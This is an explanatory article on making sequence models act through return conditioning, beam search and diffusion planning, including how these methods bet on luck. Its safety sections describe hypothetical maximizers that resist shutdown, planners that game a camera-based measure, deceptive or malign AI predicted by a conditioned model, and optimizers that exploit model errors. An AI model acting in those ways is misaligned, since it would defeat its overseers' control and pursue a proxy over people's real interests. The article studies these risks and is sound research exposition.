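# Search over Learned Sequence Models and the Return of Reward Maximization

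## How can a model that only predicts be made to act, and why did this seem to avoid maximizing reward?

A sequence model is a statistical model that, given the beginning of a sequence, assigns a probability to every item that might come next. The best-known kind is the language model, whose items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the network to assign as much probability as possible to the token that actually came next in a very large body of text. The same method can also model the log of a robot's movements or of a video game, giving probabilities for the next turn of a joint or the next press of a button.

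A predictive model outputs probabilities, so using it to act requires a way to choose actions from them. The simplest is sampling, which draws the next item at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. This yields a typical continuation. Conditioning fixes part of the sequence beforehand, as a prompt does for a language model, and samples the rest, which yields a continuation typical of cases in which the fixed part occurred. Search generates several candidates, scores them with an evaluator (anything that assigns a number to a candidate), and keeps or extends the best. The sequence model that supplies the candidates is called the base model.

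Since 2021, researchers have used both conditioning and search to turn predictors into systems that act. The difference matters to AI safety because a predictor combined with a search for the highest predicted reward looks much like the kind of system that safety researchers had long feared, whereas one that only continues a sequence seemed different, at least at first.

### Reward, return and the maximizer

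This section's terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning to act. At each step the environment is in some state, the program takes an action, and it receives a number called the reward. A trajectory is the record of successive states, actions and rewards. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, sometimes with later rewards discounted, or given less weight. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

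Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the same action in the same state may bring a high return one time and a low one another. The usual measure of an action is therefore its expected return, the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. An expected-reward maximizer is a system that, in every state *s*, picks the action *a* with the largest expected return, written E[*R* | *s*, *a*]. The purest example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines an idealized predictor with exhaustive search.

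*Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay on what kind of object a language model is, names the theoretical grounds for fearing a maximizer. One is instrumental convergence, the tendency of maximizers with quite different goals to acquire resources and resist shutdown, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach once the system is switched off. Another is Goodhart's law, by which a measure of success stops tracking what people wanted when a system optimizes hard for it. The orthogonality thesis adds that high intelligence can go with any goal, so people can't rely on a clever enough machine to see its mistake.

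*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others. Suppose a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner always picks the action predicted to result in the most happy people on camera. The chosen plan may well make people look happy on camera and do nothing else for them. This can happen even if the model's predictions are perfectly accurate, because the problem comes from how the planner chooses actions.

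### Asking for a high return

A way of acting without that kind of picking had existed since 2019. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) observed that ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards, and proposed feeding them in as commands instead, of the form "get lots of reward within at most so much time". The network learns to map commands to actions by supervised learning, which means copying recorded examples, including accidental successes. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) put the proposal into practice. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a short textbook version, which trains a network to output the recorded action, given the state and the reward that action earned, and then sets the reward input to its maximum when the network is used.

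*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu et al., 2021) combined this idea with the transformer, the network architecture behind the GPT language models. It addressed offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded trajectories, good and bad, and cannot try out actions itself.

For each moment in a trajectory, Chen and colleagues first compute the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that moment to the end. If the rewards are 0, 2 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3. They then rewrite each trajectory as a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. They use returns-to-go instead of raw rewards because the action has to depend on reward still to come.

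During training, the network receives the last *K* time steps, or 3*K* tokens, and predicts the recorded action at each state. In the experiments, *K* was 30 for most of the Atari games and 50 for Pong. The loss measures only prediction error, so it does not favour high returns. A trajectory with a low return is as useful for training as one with a high return, because each is labelled with its own return-to-go.

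The user expresses a preference only when using the trained model. They replace the first return-to-go with a target, such as an expert's score, and add the current state. The model supplies an action, the environment produces a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the target and appends the result. These steps repeat until the episode ends. Asking a sequence model for the actions that would go with a stated high return is called return conditioning. *RvS* (2021) later grouped it with similar methods that train a policy by supervised learning and condition it on an outcome, either a return or a goal to reach.

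The Decision Transformer worked better than one might expect from a method that isn't trained to maximize reward. In a toy example, it was trained on random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step before reaching the goal. Asking it for the highest possible return produced shortest paths. In a harder test, the player must pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. After training on 10,000 random trajectories, the Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, against 13.3% for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong conventional method that estimates the value of each action. On simulated walking and running tasks, where 100 represents expert performance, it averaged 74.7 to CQL's 63.9. On Atari, it roughly matched CQL in three of four games but scored far lower in Qbert, 15.4 to 104.2.

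For comparison, Chen and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the best tenth of the data, without return tokens. On the control tasks where both methods were tested, imitation averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1. So where data were plentiful, return conditioning seems mostly to have found the good part of the data and copied it. It did more where data were scarce. In the Atari game Breakout, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, while imitation of the best tenth scored 28.5.

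Chen and colleagues conjectured that the Decision Transformer needed none of the usual safeguards for offline learning because it does without "explicit optimization using learned functions as objectives". Conventional methods learn an approximate value function and then choose the actions that score highest on it, which favors actions whose value the function overestimates. Chen and colleagues were concerned with getting good scores, but the problem they described is nearly identical to the one with the planner and the cameras.

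### Why conditioning looked safer

The safety argument for language models took shape a year later. *Simulators* starts from a mismatch between theory, which had prepared people for agents with goals, and the most capable systems of the day, which completed text. The essay allows that a language model can produce goal-directed behaviour, but it attributes the goals to the characters in the text rather than to the model. It compares the model to a law of physics and the characters to the things that move under that law, some of which are agents with aims, though most are not. Changing the prompt produces a different character with different aims. janus calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, and states a prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of competence up to its own.

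The argument rests mainly on two features of training. First, the model is trained to match human text, which records people who have conflicting aims and seldom act optimally. When the next token is uncertain, the model minimizes its loss by spreading probability over the possible tokens, whereas a maximizer would settle on the single best choice. Second, each prediction is graded separately against text that already exists, and the model is never scored on the consequences of a passage it has written. Training therefore creates no pressure to make the world easier to predict, or to prevent a shutdown that would stop the predicting. A predictor trained this way still seemed able to perform well. janus cites the Decision Transformer, which got strong results from random trajectories, as "a supreme counterexample" to the view that a mimic can never outdo the people it mimics.

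The essay itself notes that this argument is flawed, because a model can produce a dangerous agent's outputs without optimizing for their consequences. For example, if the prompt leads the model to imitate a capable schemer, it will produce the text such a schemer would write.

Hubinger and colleagues built a strategy on the same picture and spent most of their paper on that problem. They proposed treating a language model as a predictor of observations, conditioning it on observations that would accompany good human work (a research group starts a project; show its report a year later), and using the output. They judged this "the safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models, partly because nothing chooses actions by their predicted results, and partly because prediction is a simple goal, so training is less likely to settle on a deceptive agent with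 some other goal. They particularly liked that users of decision transformers can ask for a stated amount of reward instead of as much as possible. This makes decision transformers resemble a quantilizer, a proposed design that draws at random from the better part of an ordinary range of actions instead of insisting on the very best. But they warned that a careless user can just as easily ask for a reward far above anything in the data.

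The danger Hubinger and colleagues discuss at greatest length is that the model may predict the output of another AI. A superb game of chess was evidence of a grandmaster in 1990 but of a computer by 2022. As AI improves, a request for excellent research likewise becomes a request for what an AI would write, and that AI may be malign. Suppose the model assigns some probability to a malign superintelligence already existing that can fake any observation. If the model is conditioned on something less probable than that, a fake becomes the likelier explanation of what it has "observed", so it predicts the faker's text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on worlds in which AI progress has stalled, or asking for less, and concede that it is unsafe to ask for anything that no conceivable group of humans could produce.

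Predictions can also cause themselves to come true. If investors trust a forecast that a share price will fall, they sell, and the price falls. A model that takes such effects into account might favour whichever prediction makes the world most predictable, even if that world is an unpleasant one. Another problem is anthropic capture, in which the model concludes that its data come from a simulation whose operators may interfere at any moment. Conditioning cannot fix this, because whatever one conditions on could also occur in the simulation. After language models are first trained, developers fine-tune them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues could not settle whether the resulting model is still a predictor under some condition or has become an agent that pursues reward. They call the first possibility plausible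 but uncertain, and say that their methods no longer apply if it is false.

Last, they admit that their own restraint would not stop someone else with the same predictor from using it to pick actions that lead to futures people are predicted to approve of. This would recreate the planner with the cameras described earlier.

### A gamble

Several of these dangers arise because conditioning on an outcome means inferring how it came about, and the more unusual the outcome, the more unusual the inferred explanation. That explanation could be a hidden superintelligence, but it could also be luck, which is much more ordinary and simple enough to work through on paper.

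Let there be one decision and two actions. The safe action always pays 5. The risky action pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 1 on average. The recorded data contain both equally often. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the rule for what a perfectly trained return-conditioned model will do. By Bayes' rule, with β for the policy that produced the data and *R* for the target return,

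P(*a* | *s*, *R*) = β(*a* | *s*) × P(*R* | *s*, *a*) / P(*R* | *s*).

The model weights each action by its recorded frequency multiplied by how often that action led to the target. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates this rule for several rewards at once. If the target is 10, the risky action has weight 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and the safe action has weight 0.5 × 0 = 0, so the model always takes the risky action. It earns 1 on average, while an expected-reward maximizer would take the safe action and earn 5. Other targets give other results.

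| Return asked for | Probability of the risky action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| none (plain sampling) | 1/2 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 1/11 | about 4.6 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking for the best outcome leads to the same behavior as asking for the worst, and both do worse than copying the data. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes the frequencies are known perfectly. Data with fewer risky actions would not help either, because even if the risky action appeared only once in a hundred times, every 10 would still come from it.

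Return conditioning is thus not expected-reward maximization, so the safety intuition is right in a narrow sense. But here, departing from maximization made the model risk-seeking rather than more cautious.

### The luck problem

Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse nearly the same gamble, with a certain return slightly below 1 against a small chance of 1. As in the table, a user who knew to ask for the lower return would be fine. They then give a case where no target makes the model choose well. One action returns 1 with probability 0.9 (an illustrative value for their symbol) but makes up only a tenth of the data. The other returns 1 with probability 0.1 and makes up the remaining nine tenths. If the user asks for 1, the weights are 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, so the model picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, when it could have averaged 0.9. The only other return in the data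 is 0, and asking for that is worse. A system that only maximized the probability of reaching the target of 1 would take the first action every time. Conditioning does not, because it also weights each action by how often whoever produced the data took it.

Their main theorem bounds how far the average return can fall below the target return. If ε is the probability that a step has an outcome other than its usual one, α is the share of recorded trajectories that reach the target, and *H* is the number of steps, the shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)*H*². The ε/α term matters most. A little randomness does little harm when the target is common in the data, but a great deal when it is rare, because lucky trajectories then make up a large part of the successes. The method is optimal when there is no randomness and the target is the best achievable return and appears in the data.

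This explains how the Decision Transformer could do so well in its first tests. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) points out that the standard benchmarks of Atari games and simulated locomotion are deterministic or close to it, so an action sequence that succeeded once will succeed again. The paper tests the method on tasks where chance affects the outcome. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles that lose on average, though one of these also gives 1 about half the time. A third of the recorded trajectories that end with exactly 1 are therefore lucky gambles, and a policy that chooses each action as often as it appears in those trajectories averages −0.17. A trained Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at the best target found for it, while CQL, which estimates average returns, scored 1.0. In a simplified version of the sliding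 puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57% of the time and CQL 70%. The return-conditioned model did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them. Randomness can also cause problems for upside-down reinforcement learning, whose training can diverge in stochastic environments, as the title of *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) states.

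Paster and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned policy reliably reaches a target if and only if knowing the target gives no extra information about the environment's random outcomes. A return of 10 in the gamble fails this test because it reveals that the bet was won. Their remedy, ESPER, therefore sorts the trajectories into clusters that contain information about the actor's behavior but not about luck. It does this with a second network trained to predict the environment's next state, and penalizes the clustering whenever knowing the cluster improves that network's predictions. ESPER then labels every trajectory with the average return of its cluster and trains on those labels in the usual way. It scored 1.0 on the gambling task and won 81% of the games of 2048. The clustering is delicate, as adversarial training tends to be, and it fails where a decent model of the environment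 can't be learned.

When ESPER is applied to the gamble above, all the risky trajectories, including the winning ones, are labeled 1 and the safe ones are labeled 5, so no trajectory is labeled 10 any more. A user who asks for the highest label gets the safe action, which an expected-reward maximizer would also have picked. The fix works because the labels are now expected returns. Chen and colleagues had hinted at something similar when they suggested conditioning on distributions of returns in settings where chance matters.

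Even in a fully deterministic world, the model also needs examples of whole trajectories that reach the target. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which the number of examples required grows like 10 to the power *H*/2. Methods that pass value estimates back from each step to the one before can learn from examples of the single steps, and can join the good first half of one mediocre trajectory to the good second half of another. Return conditioning in general cannot do this with any amount of data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the lack of this "stitching" the central limitation of Decision Transformers and devotes a section to variants designed around it. The title of *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) indicates that work on improving the method continues. Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave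 out of their analysis the Trajectory Transformer, a close relative of the Decision Transformer also from 2021, which learns from the same sort of sequences but chooses its actions by planning in the learned model.

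## How did beam search turn the Trajectory Transformer into a planner?

The Decision Transformer predicts only actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021), working at the same time, trained a similar network on the same kind of recorded trajectories to predict states and rewards as well. Their model, the Trajectory Transformer, can therefore continue a trajectory on its own, predicting how a robot will move and how much reward it will collect. To choose an action, a program generates many continuations and takes the first action of the best one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* classes the Decision Transformer as a conditional policy and the Trajectory Transformer as closer to "a learned simulator plus planner". AIhub's *sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems* (2022) compares the model to a large language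 model and the planner to beam search, the standard way of finding a probable sentence.

### Turning motion into tokens

A language model picks each token from a fixed list, but the angle of a robot's joint can take any value in a range. Janner and colleagues therefore divided the range of every number into 100 bins and used the bin's index as the token. If a state consists of *N* numbers and an action of *M*, each time step becomes *N* + *M* + 1 tokens, including one for the reward. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 11 state numbers and 3 action numbers, so each step takes 15 tokens.

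The Trajectory Transformer was tested with two ways of dividing continuous values into bins. Uniform bins all have the same width, which preserves distances, but a few extreme values can stretch the range so far that most of the data fall into a handful of bins. Quantile bins each hold the same share of the data (1% with 100 bins), so they are narrower where data are dense.

The model predicts one token at a time, given all the tokens before it, so the prediction for one joint can depend on the prediction for another. It can also give high probability to two very different outcomes. The usual learned models of robot motion predict a separate bell curve for each number, which merges two such outcomes into one.

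Training maximizes the log-probability of the recorded tokens:

L = Σₜ [ Σᵢ log P(*sₜⁱ* | earlier tokens) + Σⱼ log P(*aₜʲ* | earlier tokens) + log P(*rₜ* | earlier tokens) ]

Here *i* runs over the state numbers, *j* over the action numbers and *t* over the time steps. The reward appears only as one more token to predict. As with the Decision Transformer, nothing in the formula favors actions that lead to reward.

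A search over predictions can't be much better than the predictions, so Janner and colleagues first tested how far ahead the model could predict accurately. They trained it on recordings of a simulated humanoid and compared it with the model from PETS, a leading planner that predicts one step at a time. However they tuned the PETS model, it lost accuracy after a few dozen steps, as small errors compounded into physically impossible movements. The Trajectory Transformer's forecasts still looked like the real recordings after 100 steps. Access to a long history contributed little to this, since a version limited to one step of history did about as well until they hid each state number half of the time.

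### Beam search

The most probable continuation is hard to find by brute force. *Beam Search Description*, a supplementary note on the method, gives 160 tokens for a ten-step plan in Hopper (it counts 16 tokens per step, for a reason explained below). With 100 possible values per token there are 100¹⁶⁰ such plans. Beam search builds the sequence token by token and keeps only a fixed number *B* of partial sequences, the beam:

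```
beam = one empty sequence
repeat T times:
    candidates = every sequence in the beam, extended by every possible token
    beam = the B candidates with the highest total log-probability
return the sequence in the beam with the highest total log-probability
```

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Its log-probability is therefore a sum, which the program can update by adding one term per token. Janner and colleagues used a beam of 256 sequences. The first token has only 100 possible values, so all of them fit in the beam. The second token brings the number of candidates to 10,000, and the program begins pruning them to 256. Each later round compares at most 25,600 candidates, which is feasible. However, the program may discard a sequence that starts poorly but would have ended well.

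This procedure imitates the recorded robot: given the recent history and the current state, it returns a continuation that is probable based on how the robot behaved in the recordings. The program executes the first action, observes the real result, and searches again from there. With a model trained on recordings of experts, this method reached 104% of the expert's score in Hopper and 109% in Walker2d, a two-legged walker. Janner and colleagues found this unsurprising, since simpler networks can copy experts too.

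The Trajectory Transformer also reached goals without any reward when the desired final state was placed at the front of the sequence, so that every later prediction depended on it. This is still conditioning, but on a location instead of a return. On maps of rooms and doors that the model had not seen in training, it reached 94% of the goals.

### Changing the score

When beam search ranks candidate sequences by log-probability, the Trajectory Transformer imitates the behavior in its training data. To make it pursue reward instead, Janner and colleagues kept the trained model unchanged and had the search rank candidates by predicted reward.

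Two complications follow. A search that counts only the next 10 or 15 rewards is short-sighted, and could pick a plan in which the robot lunges forward for speed and falls just after the plan ends. Janner and colleagues therefore added a token to every time step, the reward-to-go, a discounted version of the Decision Transformer's return-to-go. This brings the count to *N* + *M* + 2, or 16 in Hopper. The model learns to predict this number like any other, and the prediction stands in for everything beyond the planning horizon. After *h* planned steps, a plan's score in the released code is

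*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹*r*ₕ + γʰ*V*ₕ

where the *r* are predicted rewards, *V*ₕ is the predicted reward-to-go after step *h*, and γ is a discount factor, 0.99 by default.

The other complication is that a reward token comes only once per time step, so the search has no reward to rank by while it is halfway through a state or an action. Janner and colleagues let the model's own probabilities fill in the tokens of each transition (one time step's worth of state, action, reward and reward-to-go) and then treated whole transitions as the units of the search. Probability determines which transitions become candidates, and predicted reward determines which candidates survive. The released code, *trajectory transformer* (2021), does it this way:

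```
beam = B copies of the recent history, ending with the current state
repeat for each step of the planning horizon:
    make several copies of every sequence in the beam
    append to each copy an action sampled from the model
    append the model's predicted reward and reward-to-go
    beam = the B copies with the highest score
    append to each a next state from the model
execute the first action of the best sequence, observe, start again
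```

The paper used a beam of 256, a horizon of 15 steps and a memory of 5 past transitions. The program sampled each action token from the 20 most likely of the 100 values, and chose the most likely value for each token of the next state. It kept only the first action of the plan, so errors in predicting the distant future did limited damage.

Janner and colleagues acknowledge that language modeling had led them to "a fairly simple-looking model-based planning algorithm". One network serves as both the base model that proposes candidates and the evaluator that scores them. A known weakness of the evaluator is that the reward-to-go in the data measures how well the recorded policy did from each point on, while the planner will usually act differently afterwards. Acting directly on such estimates tends to give poor results, but Janner and colleagues expected them to be good enough to guide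 a search that also counts the rewards along the way.

### Results on the walking tasks

The main test used D4RL, a public collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. It included three simulated robots, each with three datasets. The "medium" data came from one half-trained policy, the "medium-replay" data from everything that policy did while learning, and the "medium-expert" data from both half-trained and expert policies. Janner and colleagues trained five models per task and ran each three times. The averages below for each dataset type are calculated from their per-task scores with quantile bins (100 is expert level).

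| Data | Behavior cloning | Decision Transformer | CQL | Trajectory Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 61.4 | 61.4 | 58.3 | 62.3 |
| medium-replay | 22.9 | 62.0 | 72.6 | 72.0 |
| medium-expert | 58.7 | 100.8 | 101.9 | 102.3 |
| all nine tasks | 47.7 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 78.9 |

Behavior cloning copies the recorded actions. CQL's 77.6 is well above the 63.9 that Chen and colleagues reported, because Janner and colleagues took their figure from a later paper.

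The planner had the highest average, but its lead over CQL is within the noise, with standard errors on single tasks as high as 6.9 points. The planner's 4.2-point lead over the Decision Transformer is smaller than the effect of switching to uniform bins. With uniform bins the planner averaged 72.6, below the Decision Transformer, and nearly all of the drop came from one task, HalfCheetah on medium-expert data. The wide range of speeds in that task made uniform bins too coarse for the expert's precise movements, and the score fell from 95.0 to 40.8.

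On the medium data, which all came from one mediocre policy, planning for reward beat plain copying by less than a point. On the mixed data it beat copying by more than 40. So the search seems mainly to have picked out the better behavior in a varied record, which return conditioning also does. It found little behavior better than the best in the record. Janner and colleagues also report that in many environments a smaller beam and a shorter horizon work just as well, which suggests that the amount of search did not limit the scores.

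### What a better evaluator added

AntMaze was a harder test, in which a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal and gets a reward only on arrival. The recordings include few complete routes, so a good method has to join pieces of different trajectories. Reward-to-go helps little because it is zero along every recorded path that stopped short of the goal, even one that passed through the right corridor.

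Janner and colleagues replaced it with a learned Q-function, which estimates the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state. They took the Q-function from implicit Q-learning (IQL), a conventional method that passes values back step by step and so, unlike return conditioning, can join such pieces.

| Method | Average over five AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 10.9 |
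| Decision Transformer | 11.8 |
| CQL | 44.9 |
| IQL | 63.2 |
| Trajectory Transformer with IQL's Q-function | 84.0 |

The Decision Transformer scored 59.2 in the smallest maze and zero on the other four datasets. The planner scored 100 in the smallest maze and 60 to 67 in the largest, where IQL scored 39 to 48.

The Q-function and the search both contributed to the 84.0. The Q-function let the planner join paths, and the methods that copy or condition scored very low without that ability. The search added roughly 21 points over IQL, which turned the same Q-function into a policy directly. Janner and colleagues suggest that using a Q-function to guide a search is less sensitive to its errors than extracting a policy from it. They published no AntMaze score for the planner without the Q-function, so the results don't show how well the search would have done alone. They concluded that the most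 practical version of the method, which was meant to avoid the machinery of reinforcement learning, may be one that adds conventional value learning.

### Model errors and adversarial examples

Planning with learned models had a poor reputation because an optimizer tends to find the model's mistakes. A conventional planner freely adjusts a sequence of actions to maximize predicted reward. If the model wrongly predicts a huge reward for a bizarre movement that isn't in the recorded data, the planner will find it. Janner and colleagues compare this to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. In both cases, an optimizer searches for inputs that give a network an extreme output, which is often an error.

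The Trajectory Transformer's planner samples actions from the same model that predicts the states, instead of adjusting them freely. It therefore mostly considers actions that the recorded policy might have taken, about which the model has data. Janner and colleagues argue that this makes explicit safeguards unnecessary, such as a penalty for straying from the data. This is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of sampling actions this way. MBOP, an earlier planner with a learned model, averaged only 47.8 on the same nine tasks, but it also differed in many other ways. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues did add a penalty in TAP, a later planner of the same family. TAP runs its beam search over compact codes learned from trajectories instead of individual tokens, and looks for the plan with the highest estimated return among those whose probability exceeds a threshold.

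The safeguard, whether built in or added, concerns errors in the model, but the failure in the previous section's gamble happens even when the model is exactly right.

### The gamble again

In the gamble, the safe action pays 5. The risky action, which is equally common, pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Suppose a model has learned these odds perfectly, and a program samples several complete transitions from it, each with its payoff, and picks the one with the highest payoff.

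If ten of the sampled transitions take the risky action, the probability that at least one of them has a payoff of 10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and it rises as the program samples more. A transition with that payoff beats every safe one, so the program executes its action. But the program can choose only the action, not the sampled payoff, and the real bet still wins only one time in ten.

| Risky candidates | Probability that one shows 10 | Average real payoff |
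|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

(The table assumes at least one safe candidate.) Copying the data would earn 3 on average, so with seven or more risky candidates the search does worse than imitation. With very many, it takes the risky action every time, like the return-conditioned model when a user asked it for 10. The search also fails on the other example from that section, where one action returns 1 nine times in ten and the other does so one time in ten. A wide search finds a return of 1 for each action, so it cannot tell them apart.

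This happens because sampled trajectories differ in both the actor's actions and chance outcomes, and ranking them by total reward selects on both. A planner that maximized expected return would average over chance and maximize only over its own actions, whereas picking the best sampled trajectory maximizes over both. Staying near the data doesn't prevent this, because the data include risky actions that happened to turn out well.

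The released Trajectory Transformer code does somewhat better than this simplified version because it can score a candidate by the mean of the predicted reward distribution instead of a sampled value. With that setting, the risky action scores 1, the safe action scores 5, and the program chooses correctly. But the mean only averages over randomness in the reward and reward-to-go tokens. If the result of a bet appears in the next state and the program samples that state, a risky candidate that survives the first round of pruning continues from a single outcome. If that outcome was a win, the candidate's later scores include the full winnings.

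With the paper's settings, the planner avoids such lucky draws by choosing the most likely value for every token of the next state, but it then plans as if the most likely outcome were certain. An action that gains 10 with probability 0.6 and loses 100 otherwise is worth −34 on average, but the planner would count it as +10. None of this could show up in the benchmark scores, because the simulated robots behave almost deterministically.

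### Separating choice from chance

Banerjee and Schneider (2026), in *Cost-Aware Diffusion Active Search*, call the problem optimism bias and cite a 2022 paper in which Villaflor, Huang and colleagues found it in transformers. Villaflor and colleagues focused on driving, where a driver can't control whether the car in front speeds through a junction or slows to a stop. The sampled future with the highest reward is usually one in which the car in front speeds through, so a planner that follows that future may hit it. Return conditioning has a similar problem, because asking for a high return produces aggressive driving and asking for a low one produces timid driving. No single target works both when the car in front speeds through and when it stops.

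The SPLT Transformer learns two separate codes for each trajectory, one for how the car's own driver behaves and one for what the rest of the world does. This lets the planner test each behavior against every world code. It predicts the return for each pair and picks the behavior whose lowest predicted return is highest.

In the gamble, this picks the safe action, since 5 is better than nothing. But it would also choose the certain 5 over a bet that paid 100 nine times in ten, which is worth 90 on average. This caution makes sense in traffic, where one crash outweighs many quick journeys, but it doesn't maximize expected return. It errs in the opposite direction from the naive search.

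### Diffusion planners

The Trajectory Transformer could also take several seconds to choose one action, too long to control most robots in real time. In his thesis, *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control*, Janner (2023) gave another reason to change the approach: accurate sequence models are limited by the search algorithms used with them. The alternative was to have the model do more of the planning itself.

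*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, a planner that uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples, and it generates something new by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in many small steps. *Simple Hierarchical Planning with Diffusion* (2024) explains that Diffuser treats a trajectory as a picture with one column per time step, each holding a state and an action. Diffuser generates all time steps together instead of one token after another.

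The diffusion model knows nothing about reward. A second network, the guide, estimates the return of a trajectory, and at each cleaning step the program nudges the trajectory toward a higher estimate. In effect it samples each trajectory with probability proportional to

P(trajectory) × exp(estimated return).

The program fixes the first column to the current state, executes the first action of the resulting plan, and then plans again. It can also fix the last column to a goal and have the model fill in the path between them.

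This weighting is less extreme than keeping only the best sample, but it is still optimistic. A generated trajectory includes the states after the action, so it includes the outcome of any bet. In the gamble, a risky win gets weight 0.05 × e¹⁰, about 1,101, a risky loss gets 0.45, and the safe action gets 0.5 × e⁵, about 74. The planner therefore takes the risky action 94% of the time and earns about 1.25 on average.

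Banerjee and Schneider found the effect in a realistic setting, where a robot with a noisy sensor looks for an object hidden on a grid. A good plan sweeps the area without looking at the same place twice. When they trained Diffuser on this task, it generated plans in which the robot found the object on its first look, wherever it looked. Because the object had already been found in these plans, the remaining actions didn't need to sweep the area, and they were useless as a search pattern.

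Their remedy changes both the diffusion model and the guide. The diffusion model generates only the actions, given the robot's current belief about the object's position, so a plan no longer contains imagined observations. The guide learns from expected rewards, averaged over the object's possible positions and the possible sensor readings. ESPER made a similar change to return conditioning when it replaced each trajectory's own return with an average. In the gamble, such a guide gives the risky action weight 0.5 × e¹ and the safe action 0.5 × e⁵, so the planner takes the risky action less than 2% of the time.

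On a row of 16 cells, the corrected planner found the object in the fewest possible looks. It also beat a conventional tree search that planned two steps ahead, and took 79 seconds per decision compared with 120 for the tree search. The tree search did better when only travel took time, because it used true distances, while the diffusion planner relied on a learned estimate that generalized poorly.

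The corrected planner still selects from outside the model. It samples 10,000 action sequences for each decision and executes the start of the one with the best estimated return, minus any travel penalty. Other recent planners have also gone back to choosing explicitly among a diffusion model's outputs. *Consistency Trajectory Planning* (2025) trains a faster model to reproduce a diffusion planner's output, draws several plans from it, and uses a critic, a network that estimates return, to pick the best. The planner in *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses guidance to push its candidates toward higher reward as it generates them, then selects the one with the highest predicted return.

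Repeated sampling can also help filter out infeasible plans. Diffusion models sometimes generate plans that no robot could carry out, because sampling is random. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) merges many sampled plans into a tree, with states as its nodes, and uses what the plans have in common to filter out these errors. This improved results on all the tasks in its tests and made planning more than three times faster, since the model could use fewer denoising steps for each plan. However, the method removes only the randomness of the sampler, not a plan's reliance on luck in the environment, because a lucky outcome is still feasible.

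In October 2026, *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning* returned to beam search itself. Its planner draws a set of action sequences from a diffusion model and keeps the best few. It then repeatedly fixes one more action in each sequence, copies the sequence, and adds some noise to the remaining actions. It uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, which produces new variants, and again keeps the best. Separate networks score the sequences by predicting the next state, the reward and the value beyond the horizon.

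This planner is deliberately optimistic about what its models don't yet know. It has several models of how the world responds, and when acting, it scores each plan by the model that predicts the highest return. If one model overrates a plan, trying the plan produces data that correct the model, because the agent keeps learning from new experience. A planner that learns only from old recordings can't discover its mistakes this way. When computing training targets, this planner uses the median of the models instead of the highest.

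In *DPDP* (November 2026), An and Zhou restate the original difficulty for diffusion planners that work from fixed data. A sampled plan with a high return is only one possible continuation, so its return does not estimate the average return after its first action. Their planner proposes a next state, and a second model then picks an action likely to lead there. Ordinarily, that model weights each action by its probability of producing the planned state, multiplied by how often the action appears in the data. Return conditioning uses the same form of rule. An and Zhou replace the action's frequency in the data with its probability under a policy trained with a critic to prefer actions of high expected value.

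On D4RL, this correction raised the original planner's average score, and in the mazes it also beat the critic-trained policy used alone. The correction applies only to the choice among actions that could reach the planned state. That state still comes from a single sampled future.

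## How much optimization does keeping the best of many samples apply?

The planners in the previous section ranked imagined trajectories, which included events that the robot could not choose. A language model, however, generates every token of its answer, so a search program can return exactly the answer that scored highest. The simplest search draws *n* complete answers independently from the base model, scores each with an evaluator, and returns the best. Researchers call this best-of-*n*, reranking or rejection sampling. It needs only samples from the model, so it works even when the user has no access to the model's parameters. It is also simple enough that one can calculate exactly how far it moves the output away from what the base model would have produced.

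### Summaries, school mathematics and programs

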